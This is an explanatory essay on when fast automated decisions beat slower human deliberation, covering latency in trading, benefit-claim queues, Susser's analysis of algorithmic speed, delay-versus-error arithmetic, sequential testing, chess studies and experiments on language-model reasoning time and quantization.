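# Speed as an advantage of AI decision-making: when faster automated decisions beat slower human deliberation, and when they do not

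## What does it mean for a machine to decide faster than a person?

Automated decision-making is the use of computers to make decisions that people would otherwise make, such as whether to buy a share, block a card payment, take down a post or grant a pension. Some of these systems apply fixed rules written by a programmer, while others use a model trained on past examples. Both can be much faster than people. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults to press a button as soon as a bull's eye appeared on a screen. They took 213 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) on average, after correction for equipment delays. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used the London Stock Exchange's message records from autumn 2015 to calculate that the quickest trading programs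 responded to a message from the exchange in 29 microseconds (millionths of a second), roughly 7,000 times as fast as the adults pressed the button.

Neither task requires much judgement, but most of the decisions people argue about do. Whether a court or a benefits office would gain from a machine's speed depends on which kind of speed is meant.

### Four measures

Latency is the time between receiving information and acting on it. Throughput is the number of decisions that a person or system makes per unit of time. High throughput often coexists with high latency. The Social Security Administration (2026), the US agency that pays retirement and disability benefits, reduced its undecided first disability claims from nearly 1.3 million in 2024 to 853,000, so it must have been deciding claims faster than new ones arrived. Yet applicants still waited an average of 194.7 days for a first decision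 between October 2025 and April 2026, down from 231.8 days a year earlier, according to figures the agency sent to Congress. Queueing theory explains why: in a steady queue, the number of cases waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait. If an office receives and clears 1,000 claims a day and has 200,000 waiting, applicants will wait an average of 200 days, and that wait will not shorten until the office clears more claims than it receives.

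Two further measures concern mistakes. Detection lag is the time between the first wrong decision and when someone stops or corrects the system. Review capacity is the number of decisions the available people can properly check in a given time. A program that decides 1,000 cases an hour and gets 1% of them wrong will make 240 errors if it runs for a day before anyone stops it. Four reviewers who need ten minutes per case can check 24 cases an hour, or 2.4% of the program's decisions. Doubling the program's throughput would double the errors and halve the share of decisions the reviewers can check.

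### The steps of a decision

A decision has up to five steps: sensing (getting the information), judging (turning it into a verdict), approving (someone with authority confirms the verdict), acting, and learning the result. Even pressing a button involves separate steps. Woods and colleagues had subjects press a button when they saw a bull's eye. They measured separately how fast each subject could tap a finger, subtracted that from the reaction time, and estimated that detecting the bull's eye took about 131 milliseconds. Reactions slowed by about half a millisecond per year of age because the hand slowed; detection time did not change. Judging adds more time. BioNumbers' *Reaction time*, an entry in a Harvard database of biological measurements, gives Donald Laming's 1968 averages of 220 milliseconds for a simple reaction and 384 when the subject first had to recognise the signal.

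Speeding up one step of a process can save no more than the time that step took, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. On the London exchange, the trader's 29 microseconds came on top of the roughly 150 the exchange typically needed to process a message. A program with no delay would have cut that total by only 16%.

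The same is true of office decisions, over a longer period. The Social Security Administration's disability figure counts every day from filing to the first payment or the denial notice, including transit, technical checks, the medical determination and quality review. Software that settled the medical question in a second would save only the days now spent on that question. *Decision Time* (Susser, 2022), a paper on the ethics of algorithmic speed, mentions COMPAS, a statistical program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The program produces the score instantly, but the long written survey it relies on takes time to complete.

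Learning the result of a decision is usually the slowest step, and faster computers shorten it the least. A lender finds out whether a loan was sound when the borrower repays or stops paying, which may take years. If a system decides faster but the results take just as long to arrive, it makes more decisions before the first results come back, so a mistake in the system affects more cases.

Language models, the learned systems behind chatbots, are slower than their reputation suggests. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of independent measurements by Artificial Analysis, covers a model that OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. Users can set how much the model reasons before it replies. Its answer began after about 3 seconds at the lowest setting and 200 at the highest. Whole test tasks took between 3 and 19 minutes.

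| Event | Typical time | What the clock measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading race, London, 2015 | 5–10 microseconds (most common); 79 (mean) | Gap between the winner and the first loser | Aquilina and colleagues |
| Fastest response by a trading program | 29 microseconds | Exchange's message out to trader's message in | Aquilina and colleagues |
| Human reaction to a shape on a screen | 213 milliseconds | Appearance of the shape to press of the button | Woods and colleagues |
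| Language model starts its answer (GPT-6 Astra) | 3.07 to 200.35 seconds | Request to first piece of the answer | Artificial Analysis |
| Language model finishes a test task (GPT-6 Astra) | 3.1 to 19.2 minutes | Average time per task | Artificial Analysis |
| First decision on a US disability claim | 194.7 days | Filing to payment or denial notice | Social Security Administration |
| Human review of a disability claim at a hearing | 266 days | Processing time for the hearing | Social Security Administration |

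These rows should not be ranked together because they measure different things. The trading figure is a winning margin, which is shorter than either program's reaction time. The benefits figures include time in queues, so only part of the 195 days is spent deciding a claim. Comparing a model's three minutes with an agency's six months therefore compares working time with elapsed time, and much of the difference may have nothing to do with whether a person or a machine decides.

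### What the speed is for

Speed can matter in absolute terms, because the situation changes while one decides, or only in relative terms, because a rival may act first. Absolute speed matters to a driver, human or automated, who must work out whether the road ahead is icy before reaching the ice. Relative speed matters in trading. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* describes a cable that Spread Networks laid to carry trading messages faster. Microwave links then made it obsolete, though it still carried messages as fast as before. One can tell the two cases apart by asking whether anything would be lost if everyone slowed down by the same amount. A great deal would be lost on the icy road, but the traders' messages would still arrive in the same order.

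Relative speed also changes what a bottleneck means. The exchange's 150 microseconds held up every trader, so they did little to decide who won. A firm that shaved five microseconds off its own response shortened the whole trip by about 3%, which sounds pointless until one recalls that the most common winning margin was five to ten. (The exchange's delay was not perfectly even. In about 4% of races the message that arrived slightly later won, because of small random differences inside the exchange's computers.)

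How much harm a hasty decision can do depends on whether people can reverse it. A decision is reversible if people can undo it later with little effort or loss relative to what is at stake. That depends partly on how soon they act. Susser mentions devices that let a lender disable a car remotely the moment a borrower misses a payment. Little harm is done if the lender switches the car back on within the hour, but doing so will not restore a job the borrower has already lost for missing work.

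Systems also differ in who approves the decision. A fully automated decision takes effect without a person approving it. In an AI-assisted decision, a system makes a recommendation and a person has the final say, as when a judge considers a risk score. By June 2026, the Social Security Administration had fully automated the processing of over 340,000 claims for Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, from application to decision, according to an agency press release about its successes. The agency did not report the time per claim or the error rate, or specify whether fixed rules or a learned model made the decisions. The figure measures volume and does not show whether each claim was decided faster.

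### Susser's four aspects of algorithmic speed

So far speed has meant deciding sooner, but a fast system can also decide more often, which has different effects. Susser's paper is useful mainly because it distinguishes the duration of a decision, its timing, its frequency, and "lived time", meaning how people experience the speed at which a system judges them.

Duration is how long it takes to reach a judgement. Susser's point is that the thing under judgement has a duration too. A message that reads like a death threat may turn out, a few posts later, to come from a man whose friend has just lured him to a surprise party. A filter that rules on the message at once rules before the evidence exists. Susser also thought, in 2022, that language software was too immature for this kind of moderation, and that part of the argument has aged, since models have improved a great deal. The point about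 duration has not aged. No model, however good, can read a reply that nobody has written yet. (Waiting is no cure-all either, as Susser concedes, because friends often leave the context unsaid.)

Timing concerns when a judgement is made, especially whether it comes before or after the act. Older forms of prevention, such as door locks, require someone to decide in advance where the lock goes and who gets a key. Fast computers allow prevention based on a judgement made in the moment. A platform can block a post after the user clicks but before it appears, and a bank can stop a payment before the money leaves. Susser worries that, as the time to decide approaches zero, prevention becomes the default without anyone having chosen it. A badly drafted rule does limited damage when officials enforce it occasionally, but software that enforces it in advance every time applies the drafting error to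 every case.

Frequency is how often the system makes a judgment. Susser separates detecting an infringement from assessing a person. A speed camera or an ankle monitor detects infringements, and more frequent checks make detection more precise. Assessment is supposed to draw on a longer record. Credit scores used to change about once a month, but credit bureaus now adjust them constantly. Susser argues that this turns assessment into a set of tripwires, in which each slip counts immediately and the person has less time to notice a problem and make up for it.

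Suppose a check raises a false alarm, triggering action when none was needed, once in every 1,000 times. Someone checked monthly has about a 1.2% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With daily checks the chance is 31%, and with hourly checks it is nearly 100%. These figures assume that each check errs independently, which overstates the effect, because the same wrong entry in a file tends to produce the same verdict every time. Still, a system at least as accurate per decision as the one it replaced can wrongly accuse far more people because it decides more often.

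Susser is openly speculative about lived time, suggesting that people need time to understand a judgement before they can learn from it or contest it, and that they may refuse to accept verdicts that arrive too fast and too often to follow. The idea is plausible, but the paper offers no measurement of it.

Susser then considers how such changes affect institutions, some of which are expected to work at a particular pace. Trials should be speedy and legislation slow, so the same software might be welcome in a courthouse and unwelcome in a parliament. Speed can also shift the balance between values without anyone saying so. Citing Virginia Eubanks's history of Indiana's automated welfare enrolment, Susser reports that response time in the call centres was a key performance measure but the accuracy of the decisions was not.

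Automation can also shift delay and expense to another part of the process, which Susser calls displacement. When platforms automated content moderation, they made many errors, users demanded a way to contest them, and the companies had to build slow and expensive appeals processes. Timing only the first verdict makes this look like a gain, so the measurement should run until the last appeal ends.

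Some people may also face fast decisions more often than others. Facebook sent suspect posts by politicians and celebrities to better-trained staff for extra review before removing anything, while ordinary users got a quick mixture of software and human moderators. Lenders fit the devices that disable cars mostly to the cars of people with poor credit. In both cases the slower process was a privilege, which suggests that a faster process is not always better for the person subject to it, although Susser grants that it often is with visas or loan approvals.

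### When there is no trade-off

People usually hesitate to use a fast system because haste causes mistakes. Deciding whether to use one means weighing the loss from each unit of time a decision waits against the harm from a wrong decision, including what it takes to correct it. This tradeoff appears even in the simplest tasks. In Woods and colleagues' study, subjects who reacted faster pressed the button at the wrong moment more often, and slower subjects were slightly more accurate.

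But that is a fact about people doing the same task with much the same equipment, so it does not follow that the faster of two different deciders must be less accurate. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, while its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These are the company's own figures, from simulations of latency, and they compare two models rather than a model and a person, but the same logic applies. If a program is both faster and more often right than the people who now decide, there is no trade-off between speed and accuracy, and keeping the slower process requires some other justification, such as the chance to contest a verdict.

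## When is a quick decision worth more errors?

### The delay-error rule

A program that decides sooner than a person but makes more mistakes saves the cost of waiting and adds the cost of the extra mistakes. Let *c* be what each minute of waiting costs, *T* the minutes the program saves, *L* the cost of an error, and *d* the program's error rate minus the person's. The program is the better choice when

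*c* × *T* > *L* × *d*

If waiting costs 2 dollars a minute and the program saves 30 minutes, its speed is worth 60 dollars a case. If the program gets 5% of cases wrong and the person 2%, the program's extra errors cost an average of 0.03 × *L* per case, where *L* is the cost of one error. That equals 60 dollars when *L* is 2,000 dollars, so the program is the better choice only if an error costs less than that.

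The difference in error rates, *d*, is the hardest number to estimate. Suppose an agency checks 1,000 decisions by the program and 1,000 by people, and finds error rates of 5% and 2%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points, so the break-even point could be anywhere from 1,300 to 4,300 dollars. With only 200 decisions each, the interval would include zero, and the agency could not be confident that the program made more errors.

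Relying on the average cost of an error can also lead to the wrong choice. If an error costs 100 dollars in nine cases out of ten and 20,000 dollars in the tenth, the average is 2,090 dollars, and a program that decided every case would do slightly worse than the person. But the program comes out 57 dollars ahead on each low-cost case and 540 dollars behind on each high-cost one. Sending only the high-cost cases to the person would save about 51 dollars per case over having the person decide them all. This works only if the high-cost cases can be identified cheaply in advance, and it assumes that the program makes extra errors at the same rate in both kinds of case.

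The rule prices each error separately, so it understates the risk from a program that repeats one mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

### When some minutes cost more than others

Two dollars a minute, every minute, is a convenient assumption that often fails. Horvitz and Rutledge (2013), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, looked for a better one in emergency medicine. Their unit is the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death. They ask a decision maker to imagine having an acute illness and getting treatment at a certain time. The alternative is an imaginary treatment that either cures the illness at once or kills, with probability *p*. The value of *p* at which the two options seem equally good measures how bad it is to be treated at that time. Repeating the question for later times shows how many micromorts each second of delay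 adds. (The emergency physician who supplied the answers was Rutledge himself.)

They fitted two kinds of curve to such answers: a straight line, where each second of delay removes the same amount of value, and exponential decay, where each second removes the same fraction of the remaining value. If a treatment worth 100 units loses 2 units a minute, it is worth 40 after half an hour and nothing after 50 minutes. If it loses value exponentially at 2% a minute, it is worth 55 after half an hour and loses only another 25 in the next half hour. Under exponential decay, speed is therefore worth most at the start, and someone who is already late gains less by hurrying.

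Horvitz and Rutledge also let users join different curves end to end, so users can describe a deadline. An office that must reply by five o'clock may lose nothing by deciding at three rather than at noon. A program that answers in a second is then worth no more than a clerk who takes an hour, unless the clerk has other work to do.

Delay can also change which action is best. In Horvitz and Rutledge's model, the doctor should give a dangerous treatment only if the probability of serious disease exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises with delay because the treatment has less benefit to outweigh its danger. A doctor who applies the original threshold an hour later will treat some patients who should no longer be treated.

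### How much evidence is enough?

So far the error rates have been fixed, but a decider can usually lower them by looking at more evidence. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, worked out when to stop looking. For example, a bank checking whether an account belongs to a fraudster might start with one-to-one odds of fraud. After each transaction, it multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that transaction if the customer is a fraudster divided by its probability if the customer is honest. The bank stops as soon as the odds reach an upper or lower threshold.

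The number of observations therefore depends on how the evidence turns out. It may take five transactions to identify a blatant fraudster and a hundred to identify a careful one. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis* compares the sequential test with the best fixed-length test on a continuous noisy signal. For error rates of up to 3%, the sequential test needs about half as many observations on average.

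Reaching a very low error rate still takes a lot of evidence, which can be measured in nats. A nat is a unit of information based on the natural logarithm, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.72. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the nats from separate observations add up. An observation worth 0.1 nat multiplies the odds by about 1.105.

To accept a 5% chance of error in either direction, the bank must continue until the odds reach 19 to 1 one way or the other. That is 2.94 nats from even odds. Some runs end at the wrong threshold, which lowers the average evidence gathered towards the truth. For an error rate *ε*, the average number of observations is approximately

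(1 − 2*ε*) × ln((1 − *ε*)/*ε*) / 0.1

when each observation provides 0.1 nat on average.

| Accepted error rate | Odds at which to stop | Average observations | Error cost above which the extra observations pay, at 1 dollar each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 26 | 59 dollars (compared with tossing a coin) |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 45 | about 460 dollars (compared with stopping at 5%) |
| 0.1% | 999 to 1 | 69 | about 2,700 dollars (compared with stopping at 1%) |

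The first 26 observations cut the error rate by 45 percentage points, to 5%. The next 19 cut it by four points, to 1%, and the 24 after that by less than one point, to 0.1%. The last column shows the result of applying the delay-error rule to each step. If an error costs $1,000, the decider should keep observing until the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, but stop well short of 0.1%.

The same trade-off appears in the optimal test, which, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, minimises the cost of an observation times the expected number of observations, plus the cost of each kind of error times its probability. If a machine lowers the cost of an observation, the thresholds should move further apart, so the machine should look at more evidence before it decides. Part of the benefit of a faster machine should therefore go into making fewer errors, though this works only where the evidence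 already exists.

### Deciding when to stop thinking

A decision-maker can also spend time working out what the evidence they already have implies. Horvitz and Rutledge studied this with Protos, a program first described in 1989. It used probability models that specialists had built and did not learn from past cases. In one test, it had to decide whether a patient had a life-threatening breathing problem that called for dangerous ventilation therapy, or a minor one that would probably clear up with little treatment.

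Protos calculated the probability of the serious condition in steps. It always had an upper and a lower bound, and further computing brought the two closer together. Computer scientists call this an anytime algorithm because it has a usable answer whenever it has to stop. Before each step, Protos compared the expected benefit of narrower bounds with the harm the delay would do to the patient. It stopped when the benefit no longer exceeded the harm.

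In the urgent version of the case, Protos stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against the therapy without proving that this was right. A full calculation afterwards led to the same recommendation, though Horvitz and Rutledge warn that this does not always happen. When they set the harm from delay lower and ran the case again, Protos continued for 40 seconds. By then the upper bound had fallen below the threshold for treatment, so further computing could not have changed the recommendation.

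A more precise probability is worth computing only if it might change the decision. The Protos demonstration was small, though, and used simplified problems that other algorithms could have solved exactly in less time than Protos's method needed to finish. Protos also looked only one step ahead, so it could stop when the next step alone was not worth taking, even if the next ten together were.

### Waiting before an irreversible act

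Sometimes no amount of thought will help because the deciding fact is not yet available. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that this matters most when an act is irreversible. A government cannot easily restore a valley after damming it, so if it expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, it has a reason to wait even when the dam looks worthwhile on present knowledge. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended this reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), treating a firm's chance to invest as an option that the firm gives up when it commits its money.

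Consider an act that gains 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 100 otherwise.

- Acting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20.
- Waiting to learn which it will be, at a delay cost of 10, is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, because the decider simply does not act in the bad case.
- Acting now, with the option to undo a bad outcome for 15 in total, is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 15 = 54.

A decider who relies on a simple forecast would act at once, because the expected gain of 20 is above zero, and would miss the additional 30 from waiting. Waiting remains better than an irreversible act until the delay costs 40, which is the average loss that waiting avoids. But the information gained by waiting must also be reliable. If the wait costs 10, the information must be right at least 70% of the time for waiting to be worthwhile.

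In this example, acting first becomes better than waiting if a bad outcome can be undone for a loss of less than 25, but someone has to notice the bad outcome. If people catch only half of the bad outcomes in time and suffer the full loss of 100 on the rest, acting first is worth 37. They would have to catch about 88% for acting first to match waiting.

A fast decision-maker can also start later and use more recent information. A committee that needs two days to reach a decision must begin at least two days before the deadline, and it may miss news that arrives after it begins. A program that needs one second can wait until just before the deadline and use everything that has arrived by then.

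### Why quick choices can be the more accurate ones

All this suggests that people who take longer should make fewer mistakes, yet in many experiments the slower choices are worse. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) explains how both can be true, depending on who decides when to stop deliberating.

Fudenberg and colleagues use a model that resembles Wald's test. Someone choosing between two options accumulates noisy evidence that tends to favour the better one, and chooses when the running total reaches an upper or lower boundary. If an experimenter stops the process at an arbitrary moment, more time means more evidence and better choices. But if the person stops on reaching a boundary, they prove that later choices are more accurate than earlier ones if the boundaries move apart over time, equally accurate if they stay fixed, and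 less accurate if they close in.

Fixed boundaries make sense for someone who knows how different the options are and only has to find out which is better, but people seldom know how big the difference is. A shopper who still has no favourite between two coats after half an hour can infer that they are probably about equally good, in which case choosing the wrong one hardly matters. The shopper can then sensibly decide on weaker evidence than at the start. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, a person who loses the same amount with each extra minute and is unsure how far apart the options are therefore narrows the boundaries over time. The quick choices are made when the evidence is strong, and most of them are right.

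This account fits earlier experiments, cited by Fudenberg and colleagues, in which quicker choices were more accurate under normal conditions and slower ones were more accurate when the experimenters rewarded speed. But the theory depends on a constant penalty for each additional unit of time. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if the penalty can vary freely over time, any stopping boundary is optimal under some pattern of penalties, so optimal stopping does not by itself imply that quicker choices will be more accurate.

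A much larger study, *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026), analysed more than 215,000 moves from around 3,600 professional chess tournament games between players rated at least 2,500, roughly grandmaster level. It left out each player's first 15 moves, which players often know by heart. For every other move, it recorded the time taken and whether it was the move that Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human, ranked best. It compared moves by the same player in the same game, so differences in skill between players could not produce the result.

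In classical chess, where each player has at least two hours, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 1.8-percentage-point lower chance of finding the best one. That estimate adjusts for the time left on the clock, the number of positions the chess program had to search, and how much better the best move was than the second best. The drop was 10.8 points per minute in rapid games and 55 in blitz, where players typically have three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds a move. The blitz figure is so large only because a minute is a long time in such a short game. When Sunde and colleagues ranked the moves in each format by time taken and divided them into ten equal groups, move quality declined steadily from the quickest group to the slowest, by similar amounts in all three formats.

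The data do not show that longer thinking caused the mistakes, as Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* implied, because nobody assigned thinking times at random. Players thought longer when they were in trouble. The adjustments measure how hard a position is for a computer, but when two positions need equally long searches, a player may find one easier because it closely resembles games they have studied for years. Sunde and colleagues favour this explanation too, and argue that long thought reflects difficulty as the player perceives it. Their check using Maia, a program trained to imitate human play, supports this. Players chose better moves in positions where Maia also came close to the best move, which suggests that those positions were easier for people. For a given thinking time, players with more time left on the clock also played better.

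Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, compared the play of 20 grandmasters who entered both a standard and a blitz tournament at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands in 1998 or 1999. The players averaged three minutes a move in the standard games and 7.5 seconds in the blitz games, and the comparison used 104 matched pairs of games against the same opponents. In blitz, the players made more mistakes and bigger ones. Their average loss from mistakes rose from 0.20 to 0.38 pawns per move (a pawn is the standard unit of advantage in chess), and 18 of the 20 did worse. Some of the gap may come from players taking the blitz event less seriously, since it was an addition to the main tournament, but that alone probably doesn't explain a near doubling.

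Vidulich and Tsang found both patterns in a second set of games, from 11 world championship matches. Moves that took less than a minute generally lost less than slower ones. The exception was moves 36 to 40, just before the deadline for completing 40 moves, when fast moves became much worse. Right after the deadline, players slowed down and made fewer and smaller mistakes. Across all the games, fast moves went wrong less often than slow ones, but their mistakes tended to be big. Longer thought may therefore have prevented big mistakes in hard positions, even though it seldom led to a perfect move.

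When an office's quickest decisions are also its best, the quick ones were probably the easy ones, so the pattern doesn't show that working faster would improve the rest. Managers would do better to treat a long decision time as a sign that a case is hard and may need a second opinion. The effect of thinking time is easier to isolate in language models than in grandmasters, because an experimenter can give a model the same problem repeatedly and change only how long it reasons.

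### Knowing what the outcomes are worth

To use the delay-error rule, someone has to supply a value for *L*, the loss from an error. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, distinguish prediction, which uses known information to generate new information, from judgment, which they define narrowly as working out what each action would be worth in each situation. Recent advances in AI have made prediction inexpensive, they argue, but judgment still takes time and effort.

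One of their examples is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. A model can predict the chance of fraud, but the bank also has to know the cost of refusing an honest customer and the cost of paying a thief. If a wrongful refusal costs 20 dollars and a fraudulent payment costs 500, the bank should refuse whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 20/520, or 3.8%. If the customer is stranded abroad and a wrongful refusal costs 100 dollars, the cut-off rises to 16.7%. A payment with a 10% chance of being fraudulent should therefore be refused in the first case and approved in the second. A faster or more accurate prediction would not help the bank work out how much a wrongful refusal costs.

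Agrawal and colleagues make the point more sharply in a simple model. A safe action always pays *S*. A risky action pays either *R*, which is more than *S*, or *r*, which is less, and nobody knows which payoff goes with which state of the world until someone exercises judgment. If *v* is the chance that the risky action pays *R* in any given state, its expected payoff is *vR* + (1 − *v*)*r* in every state. Without judgment, even a perfect prediction of the state would not change the choice, and the decision-maker would stick with whichever action looked better beforehand.

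Their other example is a scan that shows a mass in a patient's liver. A machine might report a 66.6% chance that it is benign, a 33.3% chance that it is malignant and a 0.1% chance that it is not real. Whether to operate depends on how much an unnecessary operation or a missed cancer would harm this patient. A radiologist may not be the best person to judge that, and a machine that reads the scan in a second does not shorten the conversation a doctor needs to have with the patient to find out.

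Agrawal and colleagues assume that only humans can exercise judgment in this sense, on the grounds that no AI at the time could work out what people value. That assumption looks weaker now that a language model can produce a plausible list of the harms a refused payment might cause a traveller. But the list may not match what this traveller cares about or what the bank is willing to lose, and someone has to spend time checking it.

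Software can approve payments in milliseconds partly because people at the bank did the judging beforehand, perhaps over months of meetings that latency measurements leave out. This works very well for common cases, since one round of judgment serves millions of payments. When a case comes up that nobody considered, the software decides just as quickly, using costs that people worked out for other cases.

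## How do AI systems themselves trade speed for quality?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token requires a calculation with the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so a model with more weights usually takes longer. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) timed several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model. The version with 7 billion weights took 619 milliseconds to reach a trading decision, and the one with 14 billion took 1,302 milliseconds.

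Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* that each extra token added 0.047 seconds to the running time of DeepSeek models. At that rate, 8,000 tokens of reasoning take about six minutes.

The extra time usually improves the answers. More weights let a model capture more of the patterns in its training text, and written reasoning lets it split up a problem that is too big for the calculation behind a single token. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) measured the benefit on simulated laboratory decisions. The model reads a few noisy measurements and accepts a sample, rejects it or asks for more work on it. Accepting a good sample earns one point, and accepting a bad one loses a point. Without reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 fell short of the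 best possible choice by an average of 0.268 points per decision. With reasoning on at its lowest setting, it fell short by 0.057, mostly because it stopped asking for more work when there was no time left to do any.

Higher reasoning settings brought no detectable further gain, but the highest raised the delay on the slowest 1% of replies from 8.6 to 14.2 seconds. With minimal reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5.5, a more capable model, was already within 0.062 points of the best choice.

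Reasoning helps less when the evidence contains little information about the answer. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had three inexpensive models rank 100 American shares on each of 241 trading days in 2024. They simulated buying the top ten and betting against the bottom ten, then deducted trading costs. Only 47 of the 80 trading systems reviewed in Xia, You and colleagues' *Agentic Trading* (2026) explicitly deducted these costs. Raising the reasoning setting from its minimum to "low" did not reliably improve returns in any of nine comparisons. In a smaller test, run three times using news stories without company names, low reasoning reduced the daily return of DeepSeek's model by 0.09 percentage points.

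The nine comparisons were too imprecise to rule out a useful gain. The low setting also produced very little reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, fewer than 100 tokens per task. But DeepSeek's model generated thousands of reasoning tokens per task and showed no reliable gain either.

### Buying speed with precision

Kang and colleagues made their models faster by storing their numbers less precisely. At 8 bits per number instead of 16, a chip has half as much data to move and can do the arithmetic faster. The 14-billion-parameter model took 1,302 milliseconds at 16 bits, 801 at 8 bits and 489 at 4 bits. Using 8 bits does little harm to the answers, but this model stopped producing usable answers when it used 4 bits throughout.

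Their method, FPX, therefore mixes 4-bit and 8-bit precision. A model consists of layers of calculation, and rounding affects some layers less than others. Kang and colleagues ran each layer at 4 bits, measured how far its output strayed from the 16-bit output, and ranked the layers by that error. They then moved the layers with the smallest errors to 4 bits and left the rest at 8. Each layer they moved saved about the same amount of time, so they could choose almost any delay between that of an all-8-bit model and that of an all-4-bit one.

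Researchers tested AI models in two settings where slow responses hurt performance. The first, HFTBench, is a simulated stock exchange that replays real prices second by second. When the gap between buying and selling prices exceeds 2%, every model receives the same data and decides whether to trade. The exchange ranks the models by response time and gives the fastest the best price, which worsens linearly with delay. Each model starts with 10,000 dollars, and its score is its percentage gain for the day. In the second setting, the fighting game *Street Fighter*, a model reads a short description of the fight and picks a move as the fight continues.

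| Share of layers at 4 bits | Trading, 14 billion weights: delay | Trading: daily yield | Game, 3 billion weights: delay | Game: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all at 8 bits) | 801 ms | 23.1% | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 20% | 713 ms | 26.5% | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 30% | – | – | 200 ms | 80.0% |
| 40% | 623 ms | 12.9% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 558 ms | 0% | 178 ms | 12.5% |

As the model gets faster, both scores rise at first and then fall sharply. In trading, saving the first 88 milliseconds raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, only from 4.55 to 4.92. Saving another 90 milliseconds raised it to 6.71 and halved the yield. In the game, a character's move takes about 200 milliseconds to play out, so a model that replies faster than that gains nothing and still makes worse choices.

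Trading faster does little for a model that picks bad trades. The 7-billion-weight model lost money at every precision shown. At 619 milliseconds it lost 3.3%, while the compressed 14-billion-weight model gained 12.9% at almost the same delay. Speeding the smaller model up to 394 milliseconds increased its loss to 12.9%.

The evidence is stronger for the collapse than for the exact peak. Kang and colleagues played 40 matches per pairing, so the rise from 29 wins to 32 at the peak could easily be luck, but the fall to 5 could not. The 29 wins are also informative because the opponent was the same model at 16 bits, which took 349 milliseconds. The two versions were nearly equal in quality, and the faster one won nearly three-quarters of the matches.

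The trading figures are weaker evidence. They come from two shares, Nvidia and Amazon, on 5 August 2024, when stock markets fell steeply around the world. The 7-billion-weight model lost 12.9% at 394 milliseconds but 7.3% at 386, with nearly the same precision. If a change that small can move the result by almost six points, the 3.4-point gain at the 14-billion-weight model's peak may be noise. Kang and colleagues also reported only the best mixture for each model in their main comparison, which tends to make the method look better than it is.

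The experiment also assumes that the price falls in a straight line, which favors slow traders. Kang and colleagues note that other traders close such gaps within milliseconds, so a model that needs 713 milliseconds would normally find nothing left. Races on the London exchange were often decided by a few microseconds. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) puts the delay of high-frequency trading below 0.1 milliseconds and that of TradingAgents, a widely used system built on language models, at over four minutes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a best compromise between speed and quality exists than that language models can win trading races. The best compromise would be different for larger models on newer chips.

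### A world that does not wait

Most language models learn from tasks where nothing changes until they act. A maths problem stays the same however long a model works on it, and so does most computer code. A correct answer on these tasks typically earns the same reward after ten minutes as after ten seconds, so a model has little chance to learn when delay matters.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, had models play a war game both in turns and in real time. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a reasoning model, won all its turn-based games but only 21% of its real-time ones, finishing 17th of 18. The opponents differed between the two formats, so comparing two versions of one model is more reliable. With turns, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B won 50% of its games and the version that answers directly won 23%. In real time, the reasoning version won 42% and the direct one 73%. GLM-4.6 came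 first in real time partly because it ran on a highly optimised service.

Wen and colleagues built the Real-Time Reasoning Gym to vary the difficulty of a task separately from its time pressure. Its three games are crossing a busy road, steering a snake towards food, and cooking with a partner. Each game advances one step every time the model writes a set number of tokens, between 4,000 and 32,000. If the model has not chosen a move by then, the game uses a default, such as carrying straight on. Time is counted in tokens instead of seconds so that differences in hardware don't affect the results.

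The experiments compared different designs of agent, a program that uses a language model to choose its actions. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per step and 0.05 with 4,000. Time pressure did not affect an agent that had to answer within every step, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder. Cutting a reasoning model off when its time ran out worked worse than using a model that answered directly.

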